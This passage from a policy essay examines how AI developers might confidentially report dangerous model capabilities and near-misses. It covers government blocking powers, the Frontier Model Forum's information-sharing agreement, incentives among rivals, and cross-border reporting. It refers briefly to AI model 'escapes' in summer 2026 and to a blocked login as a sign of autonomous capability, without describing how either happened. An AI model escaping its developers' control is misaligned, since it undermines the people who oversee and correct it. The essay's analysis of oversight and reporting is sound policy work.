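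A government with the power to block models could make sure that developers can't avoid a block by hiding a dangerous capability. Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. If the evaluators would find the capability anyway, the developer would gain little by hiding it, and might do better to report it early along with a plan for safeguards. The power to block models would discourage reporting most where nobody outside the developer tests them.

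Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over its decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. A developer that cannot predict which findings will lead to a block has more reason to keep quiet. Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing power companies use for AI research. Such a cap would not depend on what a developer reported about its model, so the developer would have less reason to understate the model's capabilities.

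### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Leading developers already have a confidential channel that covers capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

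- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model, such as ways to get past its safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts by outsiders to gain access to a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or design better tests. According to the Forum's May 2026 issue brief, its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The agreement leaves out governments, independent researchers and developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and the Chinese companies.

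The agreement has no separate category for near-misses. A blocked login might count as evidence that a model can act autonomously, but a member could reasonably conclude that the agreement does not cover it. The Forum's brief recommends voluntary channels for near-misses because a broad legal duty could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. Kara's brief for GovAI instead recommended a legal duty that includes near-misses. The Forum's members have an interest in the answer because such a duty would bind them.

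There is some evidence that members use the agreement. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of techniques for getting past safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The May brief credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member companies. But neither document gives the number of reports or an example of a member telling its rivals about a dangerous capability in its own model. The full agreement is not public either, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

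The escapes of summer 2026 are a rough test. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, yet Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public announcement, about two months after the first escapes. If OpenAI did warn other members earlier, the warning evidently did not prompt Anthropic to investigate. OpenAI's leaders may not have understood the early signs well enough to warn anyone.

### Whether rivals in a small group will share

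A small group has one clear advantage because its members deal with one another repeatedly and can exclude a company that hides findings. Suppose the other members' reports are worth $5 million a year to a developer, and sending its own worst report would cost it $2.5 million. If the others caught it hiding that report, they would share nothing with it for three years, costing it $15 million. The developer would then gain from staying silent only if its chance of being caught were below one in six.

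The chance is probably far lower than that for a blocked login in an internal test. It is higher for a capability that rivals can test once the model is on sale, although they would also have to show that the developer had known about it earlier. The threat of exclusion should therefore encourage reports of capabilities more than reports of near-misses, if the developer plans to release the model.

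Six companies also have less reason to free-ride than hundreds would, because members of a small group share a reputation and each receives more of the benefit from preventing a disaster.

Staff who know people at other companies can spread good practice too. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice, though he is a chief executive describing his own company's influence. The effect also depends on job candidates being able to see the practice, and they would not see whether a company had sent a confidential report.

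The largest developers do cooperate when they have a common opponent. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copied their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which cites Bloomberg. The copying method, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. Like the warnings that banks exchange, the information the developers share reveals little about their own mistakes.

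The same three companies are planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is reportedly modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine its members, and if the new body could too, developers might trust that their rivals were following the same rules, but they would have less reason to report to it candidly.

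Rivalry is the main reason to doubt that developers can report dangerous capabilities in confidence. Competitors learn from a capability report that something is possible and who has achieved it, which is valuable when companies are only months apart. The Forum can limit how members use the information, but a researcher cannot forget having read that an approach works. Rivals that discuss unreleased products may also violate antitrust rules. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency could become public.

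Stanton reports that Amodei also warned against trusting self-regulation as a complete solution, because "the defection of one company" could endanger the public. The Forum's record suggests that a small group can share information about flaws and outside threats. Information about a developer's own unreleased model is a harder case, because rivals would value it most and would be least able to discover that the developer had withheld it.

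### Developers outside the United States

Chinese developers have shown some interest in sharing risk information. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax were among the contributors and experts listed in the report by Qiao and colleagues, which calls for countries to coordinate incident reporting so that one organisation's findings can protect others. It also identifies cross-border exchange of risk information as a particularly clear gap. But the report does not represent its contributors' official positions, so it does not commit any of these companies to reporting anything.

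National rivalry makes capability reports especially difficult. A Chinese developer that reported a dangerous capability to an American body would be giving sensitive information to a country that restricts its access to advanced chips, and an American developer would have a similar worry about a Chinese body. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline between governments is better suited to emergencies than to regular reports of near-misses. Some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test those models without a report, but the tests do not reveal what happened during training.

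Countries would find it easier to exchange information about types of failure than about capabilities. When Lawrence Wong proposed Singapore's pilot, he also suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions lead particular projects, AsiaOne reported. Such a group could share lessons about leftover passwords before the United States and China had agreed on anything more sensitive. But it would have to omit each report's country of origin, because naming a country with only one frontier developer would identify the company.
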